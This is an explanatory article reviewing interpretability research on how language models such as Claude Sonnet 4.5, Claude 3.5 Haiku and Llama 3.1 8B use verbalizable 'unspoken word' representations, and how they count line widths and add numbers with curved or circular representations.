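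Their test uses a small network in which one module stores who holds each object and another stores where each person is. In the first situation, Bill is in the hospital and Jeff, who has the football, is in the room. In the second, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. The researchers run the network on the first situation, but replace the first module's message with the one it produced in the second situation, and ask where the football is. If the message contains a finished answer, the network outputs "kitchen". If it contains only Bill's name, the second module retrieves Bill's location from its own records and the network outputs "hospital".

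He and Wu built a language model whose modules were linked only by a shared workspace, and got the recombined answer in 97% of cases. But a shared workspace doesn't guarantee recombination. Two other models differed only in their training data, and one relayed answers while the other recombined information, although both gave the same results for accuracy, ablation and an ordinary swap.

The J-lens swaps avoid part of this problem. The direction for "ant" comes from averages over unrelated texts rather than from a run in which the model had already computed 6, so there is no finished answer to pass on. Relay also doesn't easily explain why 63 leads to 70 in one position in the calculation and to 133 in another.

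Gurnee and colleagues tested recombination more broadly by making the same swap in prompts that required different operations. They replaced "France" with "China" in prompts about the country's capital, main language and continent. The model answered correctly for China each time.

The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four operations for each category and twelve swaps for each operation. Of the 192 swaps, 76 made the expected answer the most likely one. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised this to 101. Success varied widely by category. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps succeeded, but none of the 48 number-word swaps did. The other 34 successes were among the 96 swaps of months and animals.

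Swaps tended to fail when the original word was only weakly active. The model then usually kept its original answer, and the expected alternative often appeared lower in the ranking. This pattern and the gain from doubling the strength suggest that many failed swaps moved the activation in the right direction but not far enough.

The model's weights give separate evidence that many operations can read the same word. In the middle layers, the MLPs amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, but did not amplify the output directions of individual neurons in this way.

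In all these examples, the context determines what the model has to do with a piece of information. It might need the capital of France or the language spoken there, and it might need to double a result of 21 or apply a different operation. Unspoken words seem to give the model a common format for passing intermediate results to whichever operation the context selects.

### Why did the number swaps fail?

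Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations for the failures with number words. The model may compute with small numbers outside the J-space. Or it may represent them along directions that don't match the J-lens vectors for the number tokens, in which case the swap changed the wrong directions. Nanda gives a reason to expect such mismatches. Many models split numbers into single-digit tokens, but a model that has calculated 22 as an intermediate result probably has one direction for 22, which no single token matches.

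The successful swaps of 21 and 42 are evidence against the idea that J-lens vectors never match the model's numbers. The failed swaps of 4 and 17 look more like the failures with number words, since in both cases the number was in the prompt and the model didn't have to calculate it. Perhaps the model works directly with numbers it is given and uses unspoken words only for results it has to pass on. This explanation could apply only to numbers, because swapping country names worked even though they were in the prompts too.

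The split test from the two-hop prompts could help decide between the explanations. Researchers would need to find directions for small numbers without using the J-lens, divide each into a J-space part and a remainder, and swap each part separately. If swapping the remainder changed the answer while the J-space part stayed fixed, the model would be doing at least some of this arithmetic without the unspoken words that the J-lens can find.

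## Which tasks go on working when the unspoken words are changed or removed?

If a swap has no effect in any task, it may have changed the wrong direction, which is one explanation for the failures with number words. A swap that changes one answer about a text but not another is more informative, because the changed answer shows that the swap worked. Gurnee and colleagues tested routine computation this way by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 several tasks that all depend on the same fact about a passage.

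### The language of a passage

The first test used eight short prose passages whose language was obvious but never named in the text. Sonnet 4.5 had to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages partway through. In each case, the researchers replaced the unspoken word for the passage's language with the word for another language at the question's token positions.

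The model still continued a Spanish passage in fluent Spanish after "Spanish" was replaced with "French" in its unspoken words. But it said that the passage was in French. Asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. It also gave "Bonjour" instead of "Hola" as the word for "hello", and the franc instead of the peseta as the currency before the euro.

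The model also still detected a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text after the researchers changed its unspoken word for the surrounding language from Spanish to French. If the model detected the sentence by comparing its language with that unspoken word, the change should have hidden the sentence, because the two would have matched.

When the word for the language was swapped for another, the model named the new language and gave answers consistent with it on essentially every trial across the eight passages. Its continuations of the text and its detection of the inserted sentence barely changed. The word for the language was active about equally often in all four tasks, so the tasks differed in whether the model used it.

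The change in the reported language is the least surprising result, because the J-lens finds directions by their effect on what a model says. Still, naming a concept seems to depend more on the unspoken word than on the rest of the concept's representation. In a separate test, Gurnee and colleagues had the model think of an item from a category and name it. They split the representation of a different item into its J-space part, which typically held 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping in the J-space part put the new item among the model's five most likely outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped in the remainder.

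The answers about authors and currencies are stronger evidence, because making the model more likely to say "French" would not by itself make it say "Victor Hugo". *J-Space* concludes that the model has at least two routes for using the same fact, and the swap disrupts only the one it uses to report the fact and reason flexibly with it.

However, the researchers changed the unspoken word only at the question. When the model continues the text, attention can still bring information forward from the passage, possibly including the unspoken word "Spanish" at those positions. The model could also have detected the inserted French sentence while reading it. Each Spanish word the model writes gives it another clue to the language. The result shows that continuing the passage, unlike the other answers, doesn't depend on the unspoken word at the question. Unspoken words elsewhere may still play a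 part.

### The width of a line

A second test avoids this problem by making the swap at every position. It used eleven short passages with line breaks at a regular width. Sonnet 4.5 had to continue the passage with the same line breaks, give the number of characters in a line, or give the first letter of that number when spelled out. The last task required the model to find the count and use it in a further step without writing the number.

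In one passage the count was 46. While the model continued the text, no number word or two-digit number ranked in the lens's top three at any position in the prompt, yet it broke the line at about the right column. When the model had to state the count, it answered "46", and numbers were active at twenty positions. When it had to give the first letter of the count, it answered "F", for "forty-six", and numbers were active at even more positions.

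The other passages followed the same pattern. Numbers were almost entirely absent when the model was breaking lines, moderately common when it had to state the count, and most common when it had to spell the count. The model did all three tasks correctly on nearly every trial, so it could break lines well even when numbers were almost entirely absent.

The swap replaced every number in the forties with the number twenty higher. This changed the stated count from 46 to 65 and the first letter from "F" to "S", but the line still broke in the same place. An exact replacement would have given 66, so the swap moved the count into the sixties without fully controlling it. Every number in the sixties starts with "S", so the new letter shows that the model applied the spelling step to the substituted number.

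The unchanged line break is limited evidence, because a swap has almost no effect on words that are not active. The model also broke its lines correctly while the number words were missing, which is stronger evidence. The lens could in principle have failed to detect them, but it did detect them in the same passages when a question required them.

The model may instead have used something other than a number in the usual sense. To break a line, it only has to work out whether the next word fits, and it can do this without putting the total into words. Dehaene and Naccache point out that language models were already known to keep a running count of characters for this purpose. The count stays out of the J-space until a task requires the model to access it, which they see as a close parallel with human cognition.

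### Words that become active when a question needs them

Gurnee and colleagues looked for the same effect in grammar and style. They put one of two questions before the same passage. One asked for the next word, which the model can't predict well without responding to some property of the text, such as its tense. The other asked the model to name that property. Since the passage didn't change, any difference in the words active while the model read it had to come from the question.

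One passage led up to an adjective. When the model had to predict the next word, it output "unacceptable", and neither "adjective" nor "adj" ranked in the lens's top ten at any position in the passage. When it had to name the next word's part of speech, it output "adjective", and words related to "adjective" were active at three positions. In a passage about past events, "past" became active only if the model was asked when the events took place.

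Four more pairs of questions covered British and American spelling, formality, tone, and whether an upcoming clause would be singular or plural. The property's name was active at several positions when the model had to name the property, but at few or none when it had to predict the next word. Its predictions fitted the property every time. For example, it continued the British-spelling passage with "colour".

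This evidence is thinner than the evidence on line width. It consists of six illustrative pairs, and the researchers only read the activations, without changing them. A question about parts of speech could also make grammatical terms in general more active, including "noun" and "verb" as well as "adjective", which would explain part of the effect. The choice of "unacceptable" also does not prove that the model had classified the next word as an adjective, because it could have learned which words tend to follow such a passage without using the category.

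Another experiment suggests that the model represents such properties outside the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues used 24 examples in each of four categories: programming language, tense, part of speech and capitalisation. For instance, they showed the model a piece of JavaScript, told it to imagine the code was Python, and measured how active the unspoken word "python" was. They also fitted a linear probe that distinguished real Python from other code, and removed the J-space part of the probe's direction.

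The instruction typically raised the activity of the unspoken word by several standard deviations, but the probe's reading stayed within about one standard deviation of normal. Real examples of the other property, such as Python code, moved the probe by three to six standard deviations. In some categories they did so without activating the word. For example, a real past-tense sentence moved the tense probe by six standard deviations while "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking.

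A model can therefore hold information about a sentence's tense even when the name of that tense isn't active. It can also have the name of a programming language active without treating the code in its input as that language. Like any probe, though, this one doesn't show that the model uses the information to predict the next word.

### Copying one thing while thinking of another

If a routine task doesn't need the unspoken words, a model should be able to do it while those words are about something else. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They applied the lens at "ook", a token in the middle of "crookedly". "Orange" ranked first across a range of layers, and "lemon" sometimes appeared near the top. The lens switched to "edly", the rest of the word, only in the last few layers.

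They also told the model to work out 3² − 2 while it copied the same sentence. At "ook", the lens showed "arithmetic" and "math", followed by "nine" in later layers and "seven" in even later ones. The model was producing the intermediate result and the answer while partway through writing an unrelated word.

In a related experiment with 40 concepts, Sonnet 4.5 copied the sentence perfectly in every trial, whether it was told to think about the concept or told not to. This suggests that copying leaves the strongest unspoken words in the middle layers free for other uses. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers didn't remove any words related to copying, and the J-space could also have held some of those.

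The instruction itself may matter less than the citrus example suggests. The target words almost never became active when the prompt didn't mention them, but just mentioning a concept or a calculation activated its word or answer on most trials, nearly as often as telling the model to concentrate on it. Telling the model not to think about the concept activated the word about as often as mentioning it did, while saying the concept was irrelevant activated it much less often.

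Nanda was surprised that such instructions worked at all, and had moderate success reproducing the effect in Qwen 3.6 27B. His list of replicated experiments does not include the ones on passage language and line width.

In humans, two tasks that both need the workspace interfere with each other. Dehaene and Naccache wanted to know whether the same happens in the J-space, so they proposed asking the model to concentrate on two things at once. Gurnee and colleagues then had the model copy the sentence while concentrating either on two concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, or on one concept and a calculation.

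The two concepts did not interfere with each other. At positions where words for one concept ranked in the lens's top ten, words for the other did so 46% of the time, compared with 53% in a control that took each concept from a separate prompt. For a concept and a calculation, the figure was only 9%, compared with 29% in the control. In one example, fruit words were active at "ook" and the answer to the calculation at the next word, "on".

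Combining the two extra tasks mainly impaired the calculation. Its answer reached the lens's top five somewhere in the copied sentence in 95% of trials when it was the only extra task, but in 72% when the model also had to think about a concept.

Dehaene and Naccache take this as a sign of limited capacity, but call the loss moderate and say it is unclear whether the limits resemble those of the human workspace. The percentages measure how often the answer appeared in the lens, not how often the model could have stated it correctly. Because the model was copying in every condition, the experiment shows interference between a calculation and a concept, but not whether copying interferes with either.

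### Removing the strongest words

Swaps test only the words that researchers choose in advance. To test more broadly which abilities depend on unspoken words, Gurnee and colleagues used their general ablation of the ten most active J-lens vectors. The heavy version reduced Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-hop questions from almost perfect to close to zero.

On ordinary documents similar to the model's training data, the ablation changed the next-token prediction much less at most positions. The exceptions tended to be places where the right word depended on something the model had gathered from the wider context, such as the topic of a clinical paper, the historical setting of a quotation or the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. The ablated model still wrote fluently and chose plausible words, but they were generic and didn't reflect the wider context.

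The researchers then compared fourteen tasks. Five stayed at or near their normal scores even under the heavy ablation:

- answering multiple-choice exam questions from a test called MMLU
- picking the odd one out
- finding the answer to a question in a given passage
- classifying the sentiment of a text
- judging whether a sentence is linguistically acceptable

On seven other tasks, the ablated model scored well below what the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scores without ablation: two-hop questions, trivia questions, analogies, summaries, translation, sonnets and decoding a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet. The remaining two tasks used the same school mathematics problems, and ablation hurt the model much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly.

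Gurnee and colleagues conclude that without these words the model can still parse, classify and extract text, but can't form an abstract picture of the context and generate content that depends on it. The ablation seems to impair specific abilities rather than weaken Sonnet 4.5 overall, since the model keeps its normal scores on five tasks but falls below Haiku 4.5 on seven. A generally weaker model would be expected to do worse on all of them.

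However, *J-Space* notes that this selectivity has limits, since stronger ablations or ablations in later layers can make the model's text incoherent. In Haiku 4.5, a similar ablation damaged coherence before it had any other visible effect on how the model described its experience, so the results for Sonnet 4.5 may not carry over to smaller models.

### Were the surviving tasks routine or merely easy?

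The tasks that kept working are not especially routine. MMLU covers many academic subjects, and each question requires different knowledge. Practice also doesn't explain well why some tasks kept working and others failed. Translation is common in training text, so Sonnet 4.5 has presumably had a lot of practice at it, but translation was among the tasks that failed.

Gurnee and colleagues list recalling a single fact among the automatic tasks, yet scores on trivia questions fell sharply. They class these questions with tasks that depend on inferred content. That may be right, since a trivia question often describes its subject indirectly, but they would need to separate the direct questions from the indirect ones to show it.

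In all the tasks that still work, the model picks its answer from options, a passage or a few fixed labels. Most of the tasks that failed require the model to produce words that the prompt doesn't supply. Having the candidate answers in the text may help in the same way as writing out the steps of a calculation, because the model can use attention to look them up instead of holding them as unspoken words.

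Errors also spread more easily in long answers. One wrong word in a translation or sonnet can lead to mistakes in the rest, while a classification requires only one correct choice. Long answers would therefore suffer more even if the ablation did the same damage at every position. This could explain part of the drop on summaries, translations and sonnets, but not the failure on two-hop questions, which have short answers.

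Difficulty is harder to rule out. A model may have several ways to answer an easy question, so it can lose one and still succeed. Haiku 4.5's scores give some indication of how hard each task is for a smaller model, but the researchers did not match the tasks for difficulty. A better test would compare easy and hard questions of the same form, such as one-step and two-step questions with the same answer options.

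The choice of words to remove may also have favoured the tasks that kept working, because the ablation did not remove the model's ten most likely outputs. In a sentiment task, the word the model must represent, such as "positive", may also be the word it must produce, so the ablation would leave that word in place at the point where the model answers. In a two-hop question, the ablation removes the intermediate answer because it is normally not a likely output.

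Therefore, the model's ability to classify text after the ablation doesn't show that it can do so without unspoken words. It may have used a word, such as "positive", that the researchers left in place because it counted as an output. To check this, they could have the model answer with arbitrary symbols, such as "X" for positive and "Y" for negative. The word "positive" would then be less likely to count as an output, so the ablation could remove it.

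The comparison with random directions, which used the medium range of layers, also leaves open whether removing them does less harm simply because it changes the activations less. A random direction usually captures only a tiny share of an activation, while the ten most active J-lens vectors capture more. In their tests of how the model describes experience, the researchers used control changes of the same size as the ablation, and these had little effect. The same control would be useful for the fourteen tasks.

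A different kind of ablation supports the broader claim that ordinary prediction depends less on unspoken words. Gurnee and colleagues switched off the 1% of attention heads (the separate units within an attention layer) in the middle layers that were best at carrying unspoken words from one position to another. In the worst-affected layers, 67% of the 25 strongest unspoken words stayed in the top 25, compared with 86% when they switched off random heads in the same layers.

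The model's most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads. But its success rate at reporting a concept that the researchers had added to its activations fell from 54% to 9%. This experiment didn't spare likely output words, so the result doesn't depend on sparing them. However, most of the strongest unspoken words remained, so the experiment shows only that ordinary prediction tolerates a partial disruption, not that it could do without those words.

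Two smaller experiments address difficulty more directly by keeping most of the task the same. Dehaene and Naccache describe one in which the first word of a sequence determines the last. For example, whenever "violin" comes first, "river" comes last, with a varying number of words in between. In preliminary results, the model could still complete the pair after ablation of the J-space when the two words were adjacent, but it did worse when the gap was longer. The rule is the same in both cases, but a longer gap may also make the task harder in other ways.

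The other experiment used 63 texts that implied a concept without naming it, such as a description of a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. The model had to name either the country or a different one. Gurnee and colleagues kept only texts on which it did both reliably. When they removed the unspoken word "France" from the earlier part of the middle layers, the model could still name the country, but when asked for a different country, it named France about five times as often as before. Removing an unrelated word from the same category had a much smaller effect.

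This comparison is better controlled than the one across the fourteen tasks, because both tasks used the same texts and the same removed words, and the model was good at both before the removal. It also shows that a model can sometimes do a task without an unspoken word even when the task isn't routine. Naming a country from clues is explicit report, and explicit report depended on the unspoken word in the experiment with the Spanish passage. But when the researchers removed "France" from the later part of the middle layers instead, the model became less likely to name it under either instruction. So whether a task appears to need an unspoken word can depend on which layers researchers remove it from.

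## What carries out a routine computation when unspoken words do not?

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 breaks lines at the right width with no number words active, something else in its activations must track the line's length. The J-lens experiments don't identify it, but nine months before they appeared, researchers at Anthropic had traced line-breaking through an older and smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Other groups have done similar work on addition and grammar.

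### How a model counts the characters in a line

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and put them back at fixed widths between 15 and 150 characters. By the third line of a text, Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted the breaks correctly with high probability at every width.

The task is harder for a model than for a person because the model receives each token as a number rather than as letters. It has to learn how long each token is, add up the lengths since the last break, work out the line width from earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits. In one of the texts, the lines are about 50 characters wide and the current line holds 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters with its space and full stop, but only eight are left, so the model breaks the line.

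The count begins in the first layer. Each token's initial vector encodes its length, and a few attention heads turn these lengths into an estimate of the running total. For the first few tokens of a line, a head attends only to the last line break and writes a fixed estimate. A head that does this for five tokens estimates about 20 characters, because the average token is about four characters long. Further along the line, the head spreads its attention over the recent tokens and writes a higher estimate, which it corrects if those tokens are unusually long or short. Different heads cover different stretches of the line. Five heads in the first layer account for 93% of the variance in the true count, and eleven heads in the first two layers account for 97%.

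To see how the model stores the count, the researchers averaged its activations over all the tokens at each character count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variance among these 150 averages. Within those dimensions, the averages lie along a twisting curve in order of character count.

If the model stored 150 counts along a straight line, either neighbouring counts would be too close to tell apart or the highest counts would need enormous activations. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. The curve keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable in only six dimensions, without larger activations for higher counts. A linear probe would have missed this curve. The probe accounts for 98.5% of the variance in the count, which could easily suggest that the model stores the count along a line.

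### How the model decides to break the line

At each line break, the model stores the width of the line that just ended, and these widths also lie along a curve. Attention heads that the researchers call boundary heads compare the current count with this width. How strongly an attention head attends to an earlier position depends on the dot product of two vectors, one computed at the current position and one at the earlier position. In a boundary head, the first vector depends on the current count and the second on the line width.

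To simplify the comparison, suppose both curves are circles, with a count of *i* at angle θ*ᵢ* and a width of *k* at angle θ*ₖ*. The dot product is then cos(θ*ₖ* − θ*ᵢ*), which is largest when the line is full. If the head's weights first rotate the count by a small angle δ, the dot product becomes cos(θ*ₖ* − θ*ᵢ* − δ), which is largest when the line is a few characters short of full. The same rotation works for any width. If the model stored both quantities along straight lines, the head could only multiply them, and the product would keep growing without peaking near the end of the line.

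A single boundary head gives an ambiguous signal. For example, one head produces similar outputs with 5 characters left and with 17. Claude 3.5 Haiku therefore uses sets of about three heads with different rotations, and their combined output distinguishes all the values that matter.

At about 90% of its depth, the model represents the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions, so a simple flat boundary separates the words that fit from those that don't. When positions in real text were scored using this boundary, a random position where the line should break scored higher than a random position where it shouldn't 91% of the time.

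Interventions confirm that the model uses these subspaces. Ablating the count subspace strongly affected the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. In the "aluminum" text, the researchers also replaced the representation of a 42-character count with the average for other counts. Changing only the six dimensions changed whether the model broke the line.

The mechanism also explains why inserting "@@" can make the model miss a line break. Some of the heads involved in counting also attend to "@@", which appears in listings of code changes and can mark a new starting point for the count. When the researchers inserted it into the "aluminum" text without changing the line's length, these heads attended partly to it, and the model stopped predicting a line break. Of the 180 two-character insertions they tried, most left the line break as the top prediction, and the few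 that disrupted it strongly were mostly code symbols or delimiters. The researchers predicted the mistake from what they knew of the heads, which is good evidence for the mechanism.

Even so, line-breaking depends partly on words. In the "aluminum" text, one of the two main inputs to the feature that predicts a line break is a feature that promotes the word "aluminum". The model can keep the count without number words, but predicting the break still requires information about which word comes next and how long it is.

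It is less clear how far this mechanism extends to other models and quantities. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* compared several open models and found that size alone does not determine how well a model predicts line breaks. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* trained a small model on line-breaking and found that a counting curve emerged as its predictions became accurate. Ablating the count subspace had no effect early in training but did increasing damage as the curve formed.

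In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked for similar curves in three open models, using bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers. They found such curves for quantities the model could work out from the current token. Quantities that required combining information across positions had less orderly representations. This is somewhat surprising, since a character count also combines information across positions. A clean curve may therefore depend on more than whether the model can work out the quantity from the current token.

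### Adding 36 and 59

The J-lens experiments gave a mixed result for addition. In (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results 21 and 42 were active as unspoken words, but swapping 4 or 17 had essentially no effect on the answer.

When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=", it doesn't carry the one, although that is how it explains its answer when asked. Researchers traced the calculation with an attribution graph, which shows how the features active on a prompt strengthen or weaken one another. They found two paths that run in parallel:

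- One path estimates the size of the answer. A feature for adding something near 57 contributes to a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92.
- The other path finds the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 9 contributes to a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, which activates a feature for sums that end in 5.

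Neither path alone gives the answer, but together they give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5. The features for pairs such as 6 and 9 work like entries in a memorised table of one-digit sums.

The same table entry, a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9, is active in texts that don't look like addition. In one list of academic references, the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing this feature with the one for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in a table of astronomical observations, where the model added a duration to a starting time.

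A table entry performs a narrow operation, but its result can have several uses, including as a step in a longer calculation. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 promote the answer "9" by default. When the context shows that there is more to do, they also activate features that use 9 in the multiplication.

### Numbers as points on circles

Attribution graphs show which features take part in a calculation, but not how the model represents the numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied this in three open models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They tested each model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and accuracy ranged from 77% to 98%.

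They found that each model represents a number partly by its position on several circles. On a circle with period *T*, the number *a* sits at an angle of 360° × *a*/*T*, so numbers that differ by a multiple of *T* share a position. The periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100. There is also one direction along which the activation rises steadily with the number. Taken together, the circles and this direction form what the paper calls a generalised helix. It describes a number with nine coordinates, two for each circle and one for the line:

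*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*), for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

On a circle, adding two numbers means adding their angles, like moving the hand of a clock. The sum 36 + 59 works out as follows:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum of the angles | What it shows about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | It is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
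| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is 95, up to a multiple of 100 |

In principle, the circle with period 100 is enough to identify the answer, but 95 and 96 are only 3.6° apart on it, so a small error could give the wrong number. The circles with shorter periods make the answer more precise. For example, 95 and 96 are on opposite sides of the circle with period 2.

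To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on one sum and replaced the activation for its first number with the helix's nine-coordinate approximation of a different number. At the best layer, this raised the score of the answer that fits the new number by 7.21. The new number's real activation raised it by 8.34, so the helix recovered about 86% of the effect. A polynomial with the same number of terms raised the score by only 3.09.

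In GPT-J, a small set of attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copies the two numbers to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into the helix for the sum, and later MLPs convert it into an answer. For division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, the helix worked less well than a generic nine-dimensional summary of the activations, so the model's representation of numbers probably has further structure that the helix misses.

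### Does the model have an algorithm or a collection of tricks?

Nikankin and colleagues had described arithmetic quite differently in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). They argued that models have no general procedure for it and rely on many narrow heuristics, each implemented by particular neurons. For example, one neuron in layer 30 mainly promotes "5", "005" and "05", and the paper classifies it partly by its response to results from 4 to 6.

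Later work suggests that the two accounts describe the same process at different scales. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in one MLP of Llama 3.1 8B, account for most of that MLP's contribution to addition. Switching them off reduced the model's accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other neurons in that MLP instead reduced it only to 86%.

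The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the circle with the same period. Each group's outputs add up to a vector that points to the sum's position on that circle. Each neuron looks like a heuristic only when studied alone. One, for instance, is active for an even number plus an odd number. When the researchers switched off the two neurons with period 2, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity.

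Adding angles requires multiplication, because cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β. Each neuron in Llama's MLPs can do this, since it computes two numbers from its input and multiplies them. In questions about months, days and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons compute one number from each of the two quantities being added. In plain sums, all 28 mix the two quantities, so the neurons don't follow the formula in any simple way.

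Llama uses the same neurons for questions such as "What is six months after August?" It treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14, and converts 14 to February in later layers, even though it represents the months on a circle and could move six places around it. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the activation from this question into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer "14" and sometimes answered "114". Counting both answers, the experiment worked in over 60% of cases. When they copied the result of an ordinary sum into a question about months, the model often named the month that fits the sum.

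The model can also compute the correct sum but still give the wrong month. It tended to fail on questions such as "twenty months after October", but the copied activation produced the correct sum in 63% of the interventions on questions the model had answered wrongly.

These experiments leave little doubt that Llama 3.1 8B uses circles to add. But they cover only one model in detail, and the 28 neurons probably don't include all those needed for large numbers. The researchers also had to enlarge the circles to ten times their normal size for the steering experiments. In *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, the interpretability company Goodfire, where the work was done, calls its account compelling but incomplete.

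It is also uncertain whether Claude 3.5 Haiku adds in this way. If it does, its feature for sums that end in 5 would correspond to a position on a circle with period 10, and its feature for sums near 92 would correspond to a rough position on a larger circle. This match is plausible, but the evidence for it is a resemblance between results from different models and methods.

### One axis for singular and plural

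Choosing between "is" and "are" is more routine than addition, since almost every English sentence needs a verb that agrees with its subject. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) looked for the subspace that controls this choice in six models from four families, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters.

Schiffman first measured how strongly the model prefers a plural verb by adding its scores for "are" and "were" and subtracting its scores for "is" and "was". Schiffman then looked for directions along which the activations vary a lot and small changes have a large effect on this verb score. In all six models, a single direction was enough. Removing it made agreement worse, and reversing an activation's position along it made the model prefer the wrong verb. Reversing the position while a model was writing freely swapped singular and plural throughout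 the text.

A task with more steps needed more dimensions. When models had to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something, Schiffman found subspaces of several dimensions at two places in each model, with information passing from one to the other.

Schiffman's experiments on small models also show why a failed ablation is weak evidence. These models learned to add numbers on a clock-like scale, and Schiffman kept training them with a penalty on large weights. The number of dimensions sufficient for the task stayed about the same, but the number that had to be removed to make the model fail grew much larger. This happened because the model had spread copies of the same computation across more dimensions. A model with such copies could still work after losing a subspace that it normally uses.

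### Finding subspaces without choosing a task

In all these studies, the researchers decided in advance what to look for, such as a count, a sum or a plural verb. In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2026) tried to divide a model's activations into subspaces without making that choice.

Their method relies on many properties having only one value at a time. A passage may be in Spanish or French, and a verb may be in the past or present tense. Suppose a model stores language in one subspace and tense in another. Within the language subspace, the activations for all the Spanish passages will be close together, whatever their tense. If researchers divide the space wrongly, each subspace mixes parts of both properties, and the activations spread out. The method therefore rotates the space until each activation is as close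 as possible to its nearest neighbour within every subspace. If two subspaces still share a lot of information, it merges them.

Huang and Hahn tested the method on GPT-2 Small, where earlier research had identified several circuits. They changed one piece of information, such as the previous token or the position of the subject, and measured how strongly the effect was concentrated in a few subspaces. On a scale from 0 (evenly spread) to near 1 (highly concentrated), their method averaged 0.71. Random subspaces averaged 0.21, and the best alternative, which groups sparse autoencoder features, averaged 0.56. In models with about 2 billion parameters, the method also separated information taken from the prompt from knowledge stored in the weights.

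Huang and Hahn's method is useful for studying routine computation because it doesn't start from words. The J-lens starts from the vocabulary and treats everything else as a remainder, which their method could divide into parts with identifiable functions. But so far, the evidence that the subspaces it finds match a model's own variables comes mostly from one small model.

### Why keep some results out of the shared format?

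In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda argues that a shared format is useful when many circuits use a concept. This could explain why a model stores a character count and "basketball" differently. In his example, a model that reads the name "Michael Jordan" immediately retrieves basketball, Chicago and other associated facts, before the text shows which of them it will need.

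The character count has a much more predictable use, because the boundary heads compare it with the line width in the same way each time. The heads that write the count and the heads that read it therefore only need to be compatible with each other. A curve also suits this comparison better than a separate direction for each number word, because one rotation aligns every count with the right width.

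This explains why a model might have both shared and private formats, but not why the shared one should resemble words. Nanda hypothesizes that the resemblance comes from coordination during training. Many circuits have to settle on the same direction for a concept, and almost any direction would work. Each training example involves only a few of these circuits and may push them in a somewhat arbitrary direction. But if the pushes lean on average towards the direction that makes the model say the word, that lean would add up over many examples while the arbitrary parts cancel out.

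Some evidence from the model's weights fits his argument. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* sorted sparse autoencoder features by how closely they align with the J-space. The next MLP amplified the most closely aligned features the most, and amplified the bottom half about as much as random directions. The attention heads that carry unspoken words between positions also seem specialised, because the researchers found no comparable group of heads for MLP neuron outputs or for J-lens vectors that were randomly rotated with the angles between them preserved.

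These measurements suggest that many parts of the model can read the J-space, but they don't show that every result used by many parts ends up there. Llama's addition circuit is a useful test case because Llama uses its output for ordinary sums and for calculations with months, weekdays and hours. Goodfire's explanation for this reuse is that a model has a limited number of parameters, so it is efficient for related tasks to share a circuit. If wide use is enough to bring a result into the J-space's word-like format, the J-lens should show "14" when Llama works out six months after August. If it doesn't, many parts of a model can share a format that isn't tied to words.

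### Which of these subspaces lie outside the J-space?

To place a subspace outside the J-space, researchers must show that a few J-lens vectors can't reproduce most of the activity in it, and that the model still does the task after researchers change only the part those vectors can reproduce.

Line-breaking comes closest to passing this test, because Sonnet 4.5 does it with almost no number words active. But the counting curve comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the published experiments don't compare it directly with the J-space of either model. Haiku also does much of its counting in its first few layers. In Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens gives mostly noise at that depth, so applying it there would probably reveal little about the count. To test this directly, researchers could apply the split test from the two-hop prompts to the count at a later layer.

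For addition, the J-lens results and the circles also come from different models, because the studies of circles appeared before the J-lens. Llama is a good model for connecting the two sets of results. Its addition circuit is in layer 18 of 32, a depth at which the J-lens finds readable words in Sonnet 4.5. Its vocabulary also has a single token for every number from 0 to 999, so if the J-lens failed to find "14" in that layer, a missing token could not be the reason.

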